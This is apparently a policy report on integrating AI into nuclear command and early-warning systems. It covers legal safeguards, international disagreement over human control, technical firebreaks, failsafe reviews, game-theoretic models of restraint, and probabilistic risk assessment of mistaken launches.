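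A statute is harder to undo, because Congress has to pass another one. But Section 1638 contains only a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion, and a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise safeguards. It sets no test for compliance, requires no report and withholds no money. A President who wanted to ignore it could probably do so without a repeal, by maintaining that the new system did not compromise the safeguards.

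Congress has protected the readiness of missiles to launch quickly more firmly than it has protected human control over launching them. US law forbids reducing the number of deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would reinforce this. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the minimum of 400 is now a permanent standard, which stands until a later act changes it.

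Congress can also withhold money until a condition is met. The same Senate draft would hold back 15% of the Air Force Secretary's travel money until the Air Force delivers an overdue plan for its ageing missiles. Congress could do the same to make the Pentagon list the actions it considers critical to informing the President. This works quickly because officials notice the missing money, but the condition ends once they deliver the document, so Congress would have to renew it to get an updated list.

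In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a legal ban on using AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban is in its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, so the vote doesn't show how many senators supported this clause. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and that the main dispute was over the defence budget.

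The committee's ban would forbid the dead hand, including one that ran on fixed rules if these counted as autonomous technology. It would not affect the filter, the ranking or the briefing. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI for nuclear targeting, which might cover the ranking, but the committee left targeting out of its ban. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Pentagon policy already bars removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. The committee's ban would therefore mainly make that policy harder to reverse.

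The broadest US promise, which covers "informing" the President, has the weakest legal form because it exists only in policy documents. Congress has concentrated on launch and execution, and it could later repeal any ban it passed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the annual defence act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it a convenient place to add or remove a rule.

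### Russia's objection and the price of agreement

Russia has objected to much of the vocabulary that other states use for human control. In a December 2024 comment on a UN resolution about military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed including "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define these terms.

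Russia has a point, because states have not agreed how much control is meaningful, and one that promised it could later be accused of breaking a rule it had understood differently. Su and colleagues note that one country may equate human control with a human in the loop, and another with a human on the loop. They also report that in China the term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software and applications, whereas the American definition includes warning, planning and the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same promise about "nuclear command" but apply it to different equipment.

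But the objection would be more persuasive if Russia had proposed better definitions. Its own phrase, "decisive role", is at least as vague as "meaningful human control". Engineers can also partly measure reliability, for example by counting how often a filter misclassifies recorded test launches. Reliability in a real attack is much harder to measure, but states should respond to that difficulty by specifying the test, not by leaving out the word.

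One defence of vague wording is that states could not have reached any agreement without it. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" and Russia rejects the term, so a sentence that both would sign has to leave it out. States may also be unwilling to define "critical" actions, since a rival could learn from a precise list which parts of the warning system matter most. A vague norm also has some value if it makes a fully automatic launch system harder to defend in public.

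The record partly supports this defence. China joined the United States in the narrow promise and has not adopted the broad one. Kimball reports that the original 2023 draft of an American political declaration on military AI contained the broad nuclear wording, but the published version does not. This is consistent with drafters giving up precise or demanding language to gain signatures, although Kimball doesn't say why the wording was removed.

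A promise vague enough for every state to sign may not require any of them to do anything. In the 2022 paper, the three governments described their commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not announcing a change. The Arms Control Association says that the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

A government can make its own promise clearer without a rival's agreement. The United States could state, for example, that an officer must be able to see every reading that warning software discards. It could also state that any summary written by a language model and sent to the President must name a person who compared it with the original reports. Neither rule would reveal much about the sensors or require Russia to accept a definition of "meaningful".

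## What restraint can a state adopt alone, and does it pay if rivals do not follow?

Besides clarifying its promises, a government can change its own equipment, procedures and war plans without any rival's consent. Some changes limit what AI may do. Others, such as no longer planning to launch on warning, make any warning error less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it. Whether a state gains by holding back while its rival installs AI depends on how the accident risk its own AI would add compares with the protection it would provide.

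### Technical firebreaks

Arms control specialists use "firebreak" to mean a barrier that stops a software error from leading to nuclear use. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to list possible barriers, assess them for the United States using tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the barriers would work in those states. The Network calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot".

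The simplest barrier is a rule that bars AI from certain tasks. Kimball would not let it select targets for nuclear war plans or revise those targets during a war. Under this rule, a model that misidentified a civilian radio mast as a missile command post could not add it to a strike plan. The Federation of American Scientists recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority.

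Congress has already passed a rule of this kind for a different technology. A December 2017 law (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) bars the Pentagon from buying nuclear deterrence systems that depend on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The law covers NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, but only once and for one year, and must certify to Congress that the Pentagon has limited the risk and is removing the equipment.

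A ban on AI could copy these terms, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can read the manufacturer's name on a router, but might not notice a machine-learning component that a contractor added to existing software in a routine update. A permitted tool can also come to be used for other purposes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, calls this "function creep". Suppose the Air Force buys software that predicts which missiles will need repairs. Planners might start using its forecasts to assign missiles to targets, without anyone having approved that use.

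An overly broad ban would give up benefits. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities for AI in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety (keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control). In his Arms Control Association article, Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and weapon safety. He also thinks careful study might reveal uses so risky that governments should prohibit them outright.

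Rules may not be enough for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own. Shanahan argues that enforcing what an agent must not do will be much harder than directing it towards a task. This is a reason to add physical barriers. Kimball wants AI tools for early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. The warning software would run on computers with no cable or radio link to the equipment that sends launch orders, and an officer would have to read the warning and pass it on. If the software produced a launch command, it could not reach a missile.

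Physical separation prevents accidental use, but it is inconvenient because staff have to carry data and updates across the gap by hand, and they can bring in a faulty file. Separation does not protect against a false alarm that people believe, because the officer who reads out the warning passes on the error. AI seems more likely to cause false beliefs than accidental launches, so separation is worth having but probably removes the smaller part of the risk.

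A state could guard against false alarms that people believe by keeping one of its warning channels free of machine learning. For example, a neural network might process the satellite data while fixed-rule software processed the radar data and showed it on a separate screen. This would remove one possible common-cause failure, because a flaw in the network could not trigger both alarms.

The state would have to pay for two kinds of software and keep engineers who understand the older kind. The radar channel might also produce more false alarms than it would with AI, but this is probably worth accepting because those alarms would be less likely to coincide with the satellite channel's. Suppose the satellite channel gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and the radar channel, without AI, on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day about once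 in 10 million days. In the earlier example of two more accurate channels that shared a tenth of their false alarms, this happened about once in 100,000 days, or 100 times as often.

Staged testing lets officials introduce AI gradually and stop at each step. Engineers could first run the software on recorded data, then on live data while nobody acts on its output, and only then let officers use it alongside the old system. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable would create a testing regime specifically for nuclear systems. It would cover reliability, deliberate attempts to make the software fail, and how well people and software perform as a team, since accurate software can make its users less careful.

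These tests catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a warning model runs beside the old system for two years without a false alarm, this shows with 95% confidence only that it gives fewer than about one false alarm every 240 days. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 days in the same way would take about 82 years, and a major update could make the earlier results irrelevant. A state therefore has good reason to reject a system that fails these tests, but only weak reason to trust a system in a crisis because it passed them.

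Oxford Analytica's *US nuclear 'fail-safe' thinking may interest Russia* mentions a further barrier, which is to design ballistic missiles so that their owner can destroy them in flight after a mistaken launch. This would help with mistakes of every kind, provided that someone noticed within about half an hour. But an enemy who obtained the destruct codes could stop a genuine retaliation, so the state would accept less reliable retaliation in return for better protection against mistaken strikes.

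### The failsafe review

A military may overlook weaknesses in its own systems, or have reasons not to report them. A failsafe review comprehensively examines a state's nuclear weapon systems for such weaknesses and recommends safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has campaigned since 2020 for independent failsafe reviews.

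According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an independent committee on nuclear command and control. An article posted by Vandenbroeck says the committee recommended more than 50 steps. NTI says the government later made important improvements that the committee had identified, but does not list them.

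In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up an independent advisory committee for a new review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 posture review, as quoted by NTI, that the committee's review would cover NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. NTI says the aim was to find safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use prompted by a false warning.

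NTI reports that the review covered all US nuclear systems and ended in 2024. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* adds that Congress received a briefing on it. Neither account gives findings or recommendations, so they don't show whether the committee examined AI, whether it found serious faults, or whether the Pentagon corrected them. A published list of faults would help an attacker, so there is good reason to keep them secret. But the Pentagon could say how many recommendations it has accepted and how many it has carried out without describing any weakness.

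A failsafe review also goes out of date. This one ended more than a year before the head of STRATCOM told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission, so it could not have tested any software the command installed in between. In 2026, NTI called for new reviews, covering AI, in every nuclear-armed state. The Pentagon is unlikely to announce another failsafe review in a new nuclear posture review, because it does not plan to write a new posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 posture review was good enough. Congress could still order another failsafe review by law.

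NTI and its partners have held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Attending does not commit a government to a review, and NTI does not report that any of the five has started one. NTI's co-chairs, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, argue that every nuclear-armed state has a "vital national interest" in preventing a mistake from turning into a disaster. They are right that this interest does not depend on what rivals do, since a state that launched by mistake would probably suffer retaliation. A review also leaves weapons and alert levels unchanged, so a rival that refused to hold its own would gain no military advantage.

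### Changes of posture

Firebreaks and reviews are meant to prevent errors or contain them inside a system. A state can also reduce the harm from errors that get through by changing its posture, meaning how ready it keeps its weapons and when it plans to use them.

A state could stop relying on launch on warning by removing from its plans every option that requires firing before a detonation. It could lower alert levels by physically changing the weapons, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles so that a launch takes hours or days. Or it could keep the missiles ready but give the leader more time, perhaps with a rule that commanders may not ask for a launch decision until people outside the warning centre have checked the evidence. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* recommends giving the chain of command more time, as far as possible, to evaluate the situation and review intelligence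 before considering nuclear use.

Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A frightened leader could abandon a new war plan in a moment, and a rival can't see what the plan says. Keeping warheads in storage makes a mistaken launch much harder. But if a state took them out again during a crisis, its rival might think it was preparing to attack.

More time helps because people tend to discover the error behind a false alarm. If, for illustration, they had a 20% chance of finding it in each minute, about 33% of false alarms would still be undetected after 5 minutes, 11% after 10 minutes and 1% after 20 minutes. Finding an error that had spread to several displays might take longer. But even a very convincing false alarm ends once the warheads' expected arrival time passes without an explosion.

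Waiting exposes a false alarm whether the cause was a broken chip, sunlight on a cloud, a neural network or an intruder's fake signal. It also exposes errors that better software cannot remove because its designers did not anticipate them. The ability to wait reduces the harm from missed attacks too, because a state whose forces can survive a first strike can retaliate even if its sensors detected nothing.

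Waiting does not correct every false belief. If a faulty intelligence summary convinces a leader that a rival will attack sometime next month, the leader cannot disprove it by waiting for a predicted moment of impact to pass. Delay can still help by leaving room for diplomacy. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can itself calm a crisis.

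Advocates of AI also want to give leaders more time to decide, but faster analysis might add only a few minutes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that an American leader might have less than 20 minutes to decide on retaliation. A state that could wait for a detonation would not have to decide within those 20 minutes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop noted that there are several ways to create decision time, some of which might be less risky than AI.

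The main objection to waiting is that it exposes missiles in silos, because silos do not move and a rival knows where to aim. If the United States waited for the first detonations, it could lose most of its 400 or so land-based missiles before firing any, and a rival that expected it to wait might find a first strike more tempting. The President might also die in the attack, so the country would need command posts that could survive and a clear line of authority. It would need much the same to avoid relying on automated retaliation.

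The objection is much weaker for a state with missile submarines at sea. A rival that destroyed every silo would have used hundreds of warheads and still face retaliation from the submarines. Some strategists value silos because an attacker must use so many warheads on them, but the attacker would need that many whether or not the missiles were ready to launch on warning. The objection would become stronger if AI made submarines easy to find, which Shanahan considers especially destabilising. It is already strong for a state that keeps most of its weapons in silos or at known bases.

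A state could respond by moving its weapons out of silos or relying less on silo-based weapons, but either would take years and cost money. To lower the missiles' alert level, the United States would also have to repeal a legal ban. The Cipher Brief reported that the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 already contained such a ban. In that year's defence legislation, Congress also ordered a search for ways to prevent mistaken launches, although lowering the alert level is one of the most direct.

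### Two states and one decision

Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to use AI in their warning systems. In either country, AI would add a 3 in 10,000 chance per year that the country launches because of an error by its own AI. But AI would also make retaliation more certain and so reduce the chance that the other country attacks. This reduction would be 1 in 10,000 per year if the rival did not use AI and 2 in 10,000 if it did, because a rival with AI would have a greater advantage in a first strike against a country without it.

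These numbers are invented. Suppose again that a false launch harms the country that makes it as much as an attack would. If B abstains, A's AI adds 3 in 10,000 to A's yearly risk and removes 1 in 10,000, for a net rise of 2 in 10,000. If B deploys, A's AI still adds 3 but removes 2, for a net rise of 1 in 10,000. A is safer without AI in both cases, so it can decide without knowing what B has chosen.

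The answer changes if AI gives more protection. The table shows how deploying AI would change A's own risk under three assumptions, in chances per 10,000 a year.

| How much AI lowers the risk of attack | Change in A's risk if B abstains | Change in A's risk if B deploys | Safest choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 if the rival abstains, by 2 if it deploys | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | Abstain |
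| By 1 if the rival abstains, by 4 if it deploys | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Do the same as B |
| By 4 in both cases | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Deploy |

When the 2 becomes a 4, restraint depends on agreement. If both countries abstain, neither has a reason to change, but if B deploys, A is safer deploying too. Both would still be better off if neither deployed. B's AI exposes A to B's false launches, which adds 3 in 10,000 to A's risk, and A can lower its risk by only 1 in 10,000 by deploying its own. (This assumes that B's AI doesn't make B less likely to attack.) An agreement could get both countries to abstain, as long as each believed that the other was keeping to it.

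If AI lowered the risk of attack by 4 in 10,000 in both cases, each country would deploy it whatever the other did, and both would again end up 2 in 10,000 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would be harder to keep here because each country would become safer by cheating.

So far A has counted only its own losses, but its false launch would also destroy cities in B. Suppose that AI lowers the risk of attack by 4 in 10,000 and that both countries deploy it. A considers its AI worthwhile because it makes A safer by 1 in 10,000 on balance, but it also exposes B to a 3 in 10,000 chance of a false launch by A.

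A's AI would also bring B some benefit, because B avoids A's retaliation if it never attacks. Suppose B would suffer a quarter as much as A in a war that B had started, since B would have destroyed many of A's weapons first. The combined benefit is then 4 + 1 = 5 and the combined harm is 3 + 3 = 6, so A's AI would leave the two countries worse off overall. A state that counts only its own losses can therefore restrain itself too little. This result depends on how one-sided a deliberate attack would be. If B would suffer more than half as much as A, A's AI would do more good than harm overall.

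Nobody knows the real numbers, which would differ from one use of AI to another. Software that predicts equipment failures might add almost no accident risk, so even a small benefit would justify it. Software that judges whether an attack is under way would have to provide a lot of protection to make up for its errors.

### The competitive case

Military advocates of AI usually cite its speed. Kimball quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, saying in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage" and improve deterrence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Cotton also expected AI to help combine nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data-sharing with allies. In its 2026 report, the Federation says that the Pentagon treats AI adoption as a race in its "AI-First" strategy.

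The case against unilateral restraint is that a rival able to find targets and plan strikes faster might destroy a slower state's forces before its leader had decided what to do. Allies who doubted that the slower state could protect them might seek nuclear weapons of their own. The slower state would gain nothing in return for its restraint if the rival could not see it or chose not to copy it. A state that waited might also lack the data and trained staff to catch up when it needed to.

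It is unclear how much states are racing to put AI into nuclear command. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into their nuclear command-and-control systems. A year earlier, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Events in the intervening year may explain some of the difference, but neither article documents a particular Chinese or Russian system.

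The Pentagon claims that China is moving towards launch on warning, but this is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association points out that China's policy document mentions improving early warning and rapid response but does not confirm the claim. If the Pentagon is right, the United States has more reason to worry about Chinese false alarms. But putting AI into American warning systems would not make Chinese systems more accurate, and faster American strike planning might make Chinese leaders more willing to fire on a warning.

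The case for matching a rival's AI is strong where the faster side wins, as it might in an air battle. It is weak for retaliation by submarines that can stay hidden for weeks, because an order that takes two hours deters nearly as well as one that takes two minutes. A rival's use of AI also does not correct the errors in a state's own systems, so if the rival installs warning software that mistakes clouds for missiles, the state does not become safer by installing it too.

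A state can also answer many threats from a rival's AI without using AI in its own nuclear command. If B learns to track mobile missile launchers, A could build decoys, move the launchers more often or send more submarines to sea. A should therefore compare the benefit of AI with that of the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Suppose that AI alone would lower A's risk of attack by 4 in 10,000, and extra submarines alone would lower it by 3.5 in 10,000. If A had the extra submarines, adding AI would lower the risk of attack by only another 0.5 in 10,000, while adding an accident risk of 3 in 10,000. The submarines would cost far more than the software, which is probably the best practical argument for the software.

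The United States loses relatively little by waiting at present. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop thought that much of the American system was too old to support AI immediately, which leaves time to decide where AI belongs while engineers design the replacements. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. A state that waits can adopt AI later and learn from others' tests. If it adopts AI now and dismisses the staff who ran the older system, it may struggle to go back.

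A state that abstained from AI while its rivals did not would probably lose most in cyber defence. NTI cites a GAO finding of "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all the weapons systems the Pentagon was developing. An attacker with AI might find such flaws faster than human defenders could repair them. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report lists the discovery of cyber vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses of AI, and a state can do much of this work on copies of its software, away from any live warning display.

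A state that keeps AI out of its warning system has a lower risk of accidents even if it tells nobody. But the Federation's 2025 workshop warned that rivals may assume the worst, including that a state has connected its early-warning system to an automated launch. A state that abstained in secret could still frighten its rival into keeping missiles on higher alert, so it has good reason to announce what it has decided not to build.

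## How can the risk be measured?

So far, comparisons between AI and restraint have used invented accident rates, such as 3 in 10,000 a year. The real rates can't be estimated from history, because no state has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, without authority or through miscalculation, as Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record*. Engineers have the same problem with reactor accidents, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each step, and combines the estimates.

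### From a false alarm to a launch

An event tree starts with a fault and follows it forwards, branching wherever a safeguard either stops it or fails. Suppose a state's sensors produce 100 false alarms a year. The table uses invented probabilities to show how many get through each safeguard.

| Step | Chance that the error gets through | Errors per year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor gives a false alarm | | 100 |
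| The cross-check with a second sensor fails | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Officers mistakenly assess an attack | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 20 | 0.001 |

This state would launch by mistake about once in 1,000 years.

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. If several causes must all occur, an "AND" joins them and the analyst multiplies their chances. If any one cause is enough, an "OR" joins them and the analyst adds their chances, which is accurate enough when they are small. In the example, the cross-check might fail because the radar gives a false signal of its own (4 in 1,000), or because the radar is out of service and officers go ahead without it (6 in 1,000). These add up to the 1 in 100 in the table.

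A common-cause failure would add a third cause. If the state used the same AI model on both sensors, and a flaw in the model made the cross-check fail another 10 times in 1,000, mistaken launches would happen twice as often.

The chances also depend on circumstances. In a crisis, officers might wrongly conclude that an attack is under way 1 time in 5, and the leader might launch in half of those cases. The rate of mistaken launches would then be 0.1 per year of crisis, a hundred times the normal rate. A state that spent 1% of its time in crisis would face about as much risk in that 1% as in the other 99%.

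### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree of how the United States or Russia could launch in response to mistaken signs of attack. The signs could come from ordinary false alarms or from a terrorist nuclear explosion that looked like part of a missile strike. The model relaxes the two-sensor rule in a crisis, so an alarm from one kind of sensor can reach the leader if nobody explains it in time.

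The model's main inputs come from the paper and from the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013). The model uses the American alarm figures for Russia too.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that officers had to evaluate | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that a second sensor seemed to confirm | 0 or 2 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Up to three crises in 50 years |
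| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Average time needed to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches when tension is low | Anywhere from 0% to 100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anywhere from 0% to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

A computer drew a value for each uncertain input, calculated the yearly risk of a mistaken launch, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median result was 0.9%, or about one launch in 110 years. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, or from one launch in 5,000 years to one in 14. Under the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the middle 90% ran from 0.001% to 5%.

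Barrett and colleagues compare their result with an estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the chance of nuclear war between the two countries at about 1% a year. The agreement between the two figures is weak support for the model, because Hellman's figure also covers deliberate war and the model's crisis rate comes from him.

Crises take up little more than half a day a year on average in the model, but they account for about half of the mean risk. The main reason is the lack of time. The model puts the share of alarms still unexplained when the time to decide runs out at

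e^(−*w*/*y*),

where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to explain an alarm. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, only about 1% of alarms remain unexplained after 16 minutes, the model's most likely figure for a Russian leader in a crisis who hears of approaching land-based missiles. If the warning is of missiles from a nearby submarine, the most likely figure is practically zero minutes, so nearly every alarm remains unexplained.

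This is why the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other was doing so. Lowering alert levels half the time in both countries would reduce it to 0.5%.

The least certain inputs are the chances that a leader would launch. The 33% figure is what a standard statistical formula gives when an event has had one opportunity to happen and did not. The 50% figure represents complete ignorance. If leaders in a crisis would launch on 1 in 1,000 of the alarms that reached them, the crisis part of the mean risk would be 500 times smaller. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values. They think that some inputs are probably too high, but that the model could still underestimate the total risk because it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

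When the researchers assumed half as many false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than half. This is because they estimated the chance that officers will refer an alarm to the leader from the number of past alarms that officers did not refer. Thirty such alarms imply an average chance of 1 in 32 that the next one will be referred, while 15 imply 1 in 17, so assuming fewer past alarms raises the estimated chance of referral. AI that reduced future false alarms would not change the past record, so it could reduce the risk by more than this result suggests.

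The model does not include AI, which could change nearly all of its inputs, including the number of alarms and leaders' readiness to believe them. The same fault tree could represent these effects, but someone would have to measure them.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

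Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about three million trials without a failure. Nuclear missiles have stood ready for about 65 years without an accidental launch, which shows only that the yearly rate is below about 4.6%. That record is consistent with a yearly rate of 1 in 25 or 1 in 25 million. Barrett and colleagues checked their model with a similar test. The 37 years to 2012 put the upper limit at 8% a year, and their mean estimate of 2% is well below it, as almost any estimate that people find believable would be.

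The trials must also resemble the situation that matters. Around 1980, the United States recorded nearly seven routine warning conferences a day. At that rate, three million trials would take about 1,200 years, and hardly any would take place in a crisis. Simulated alarms would be faster, but they have the limits already described.

### Limits for warheads and reactors

The United States has nevertheless set very low limits for some nuclear accidents. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of US nuclear weapons, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that an early Pentagon study assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s,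 it was unclear whether such limits applied to one weapon or all of them, or whether they covered a year or a weapon's lifetime.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits on the risk that a warhead detonates because its own components malfunction. These limits, known as the Walske criteria, remain essentially the same today.

| Standard | Event | Limit |
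|---|---|---|
| Walske criteria, normal conditions | A warhead detonates before it receives the signal that prepares it for arming | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per warhead lifetime |
| Walske criteria, abnormal conditions | The same, in a fire, crash or other accident | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |
| US reactor benchmark, 1986 | A reactor accident releases a large amount of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation |
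| Saltini and Pan's example, 2024 | A state launches a nuclear weapon by accident | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

Checking the second limit by experiment would require burning a million warheads, and Sandia's engineers found that too few weapons had been in accidents to calculate a rate. When they tested components in fires and crashes, circuit boards melted and made connections that should have been impossible. They therefore designed safeguards whose behaviour they could predict. Barriers keep electricity away from the detonators, and switches let it through only after receiving a complex signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If a fire gets hot enough to threaten the barriers, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails before they do.

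Two such safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 can together meet the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 if they fail independently. In 1961, however, a single accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on a bomb when the bomber carrying it broke apart over North Carolina and the bomb fell. Weaver says safeguards become harder to make truly independent as a system gets more complex. This is a bad sign for AI, because a neural network has no equivalent of a part known to melt at a certain temperature.

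The Walske criteria also do not apply to a launch based on a false belief. If a President believed a false alarm and ordered a launch, a warhead that received the correct signals and exploded over Moscow would have worked as intended. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) describes a separate inadvertent launch analysis, usually based on a fault tree, that the armed services normally carried out for each weapon system. But that analysis covered accidental or unintentional launches, so it presumably would not cover a launch that a leader ordered deliberately but mistakenly either.

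Reactor safety rules come closer to what AI in nuclear command would need, because they cover the whole chain of events that leads to an accident. Saltini and Pan describe how US regulators at first mostly required particular safety equipment, without considering how likely each accident was. Regulators began to calculate those probabilities in the 1970s, and later gave operators more freedom in how to reach a required result. The regulators illustrate this approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

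### Proposed standards for AI

Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to adopt a similar approach. States would first agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set measurable limits, such as the one in the table. A state would draw an event tree for each fault that could start an accident. For example, an AI system might invent data about a threat. Another system might correct the data, or an operator might check it against the original sensor readings. If neither caught the error, the false data could end up in a recommendation to strike. If the total risk from all such faults exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

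A state could meet the goal and still exceed the limit. Suppose its yearly risk of accidental launch is 1 in 1,000 and AI would reduce it to 1 in 2,000. The AI meets the goal because it lowers the risk, but the remaining risk is still 5,000 times the limit. The limit is also about 90,000 times lower than the median estimate in the Barrett model. If that model is even roughly right, today's systems would exceed the limit without any AI, and a state would have to change much more than its software to meet it.

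A memo from the Federation of American Scientists focuses on who would assess the risk. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices, and the agency that maintains US warheads would write the assessment framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

They would measure how often a model invents information when given data like the data it would handle in its intended job. They would also test whether operators trust the model too much when tired, distracted or under pressure, and whether the model and its operators withstand attacks. These tests are sensible, and the test of operators' trust addresses a weakness of the experiments on automation bias, in which people worked without pressure.

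But the memo sets no failing score or other result that would oblige anyone to reject a system. It also makes STRATCOM, which wants the AI, one of its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable report comes closer to a rule for rejecting systems. It proposes that no AI tool should move from a support task to a riskier one without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. That would guard against function creep, but the report doesn't say what result should bar a tool from the riskier task.

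### Can such numbers be trusted?

Unlike a worn part, which might fail at random on any day, a program may fail whenever it receives a certain input and work perfectly the rest of the time. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often it receives that input, which might never appear in ten quiet years but appear daily in a crisis.

Even the old alarm totals varied too much from year to year to fit a random process with a constant rate. If alarms had occurred at random at their average rate of about 143 a year, nearly every yearly total would have been between 119 and 167, but the actual totals ranged from 43 to 255. The Barrett model accounts for this variation by drawing from all the observed totals. It does not explain why they differed, so it can't be used to predict how many alarms new software would produce.

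Human behaviour is harder still to measure. Drills with planted false alarms can show how often warning officers miss an error, but not whether a President would start a nuclear war. Saltini and Pan concede that their method deals poorly with human and organisational factors. They would keep several layers of safeguards as well as a numerical limit, as reactor regulators do.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the inputs to a risk estimate. Barrett and colleagues relied on thirty-year-old alarm figures because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. An independent committee with security clearances, like the one that carried out the failsafe review, could check an official estimate without publishing it, but the public would have to trust the committee's findings.

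A numerical risk estimate can also make people feel safer than they are. An official under pressure to meet a risk limit could appear to meet it by leaving a common-cause failure out of the fault tree. Vague assurances can mislead too, such as the old military claim, quoted by Weaver, that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". Saltini and Pan argue that states that tried and failed to calculate the risk would at least learn that promises of human control are not enough.

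The best reply to these objections is that choosing between two designs requires much less precision than predicting a war. In the Barrett model, moving submarines away reduces the risk more than lowering alert levels for half of the time. This holds whether or not leaders would launch outside a crisis, even though the median risk differs by a factor of three between those two cases.

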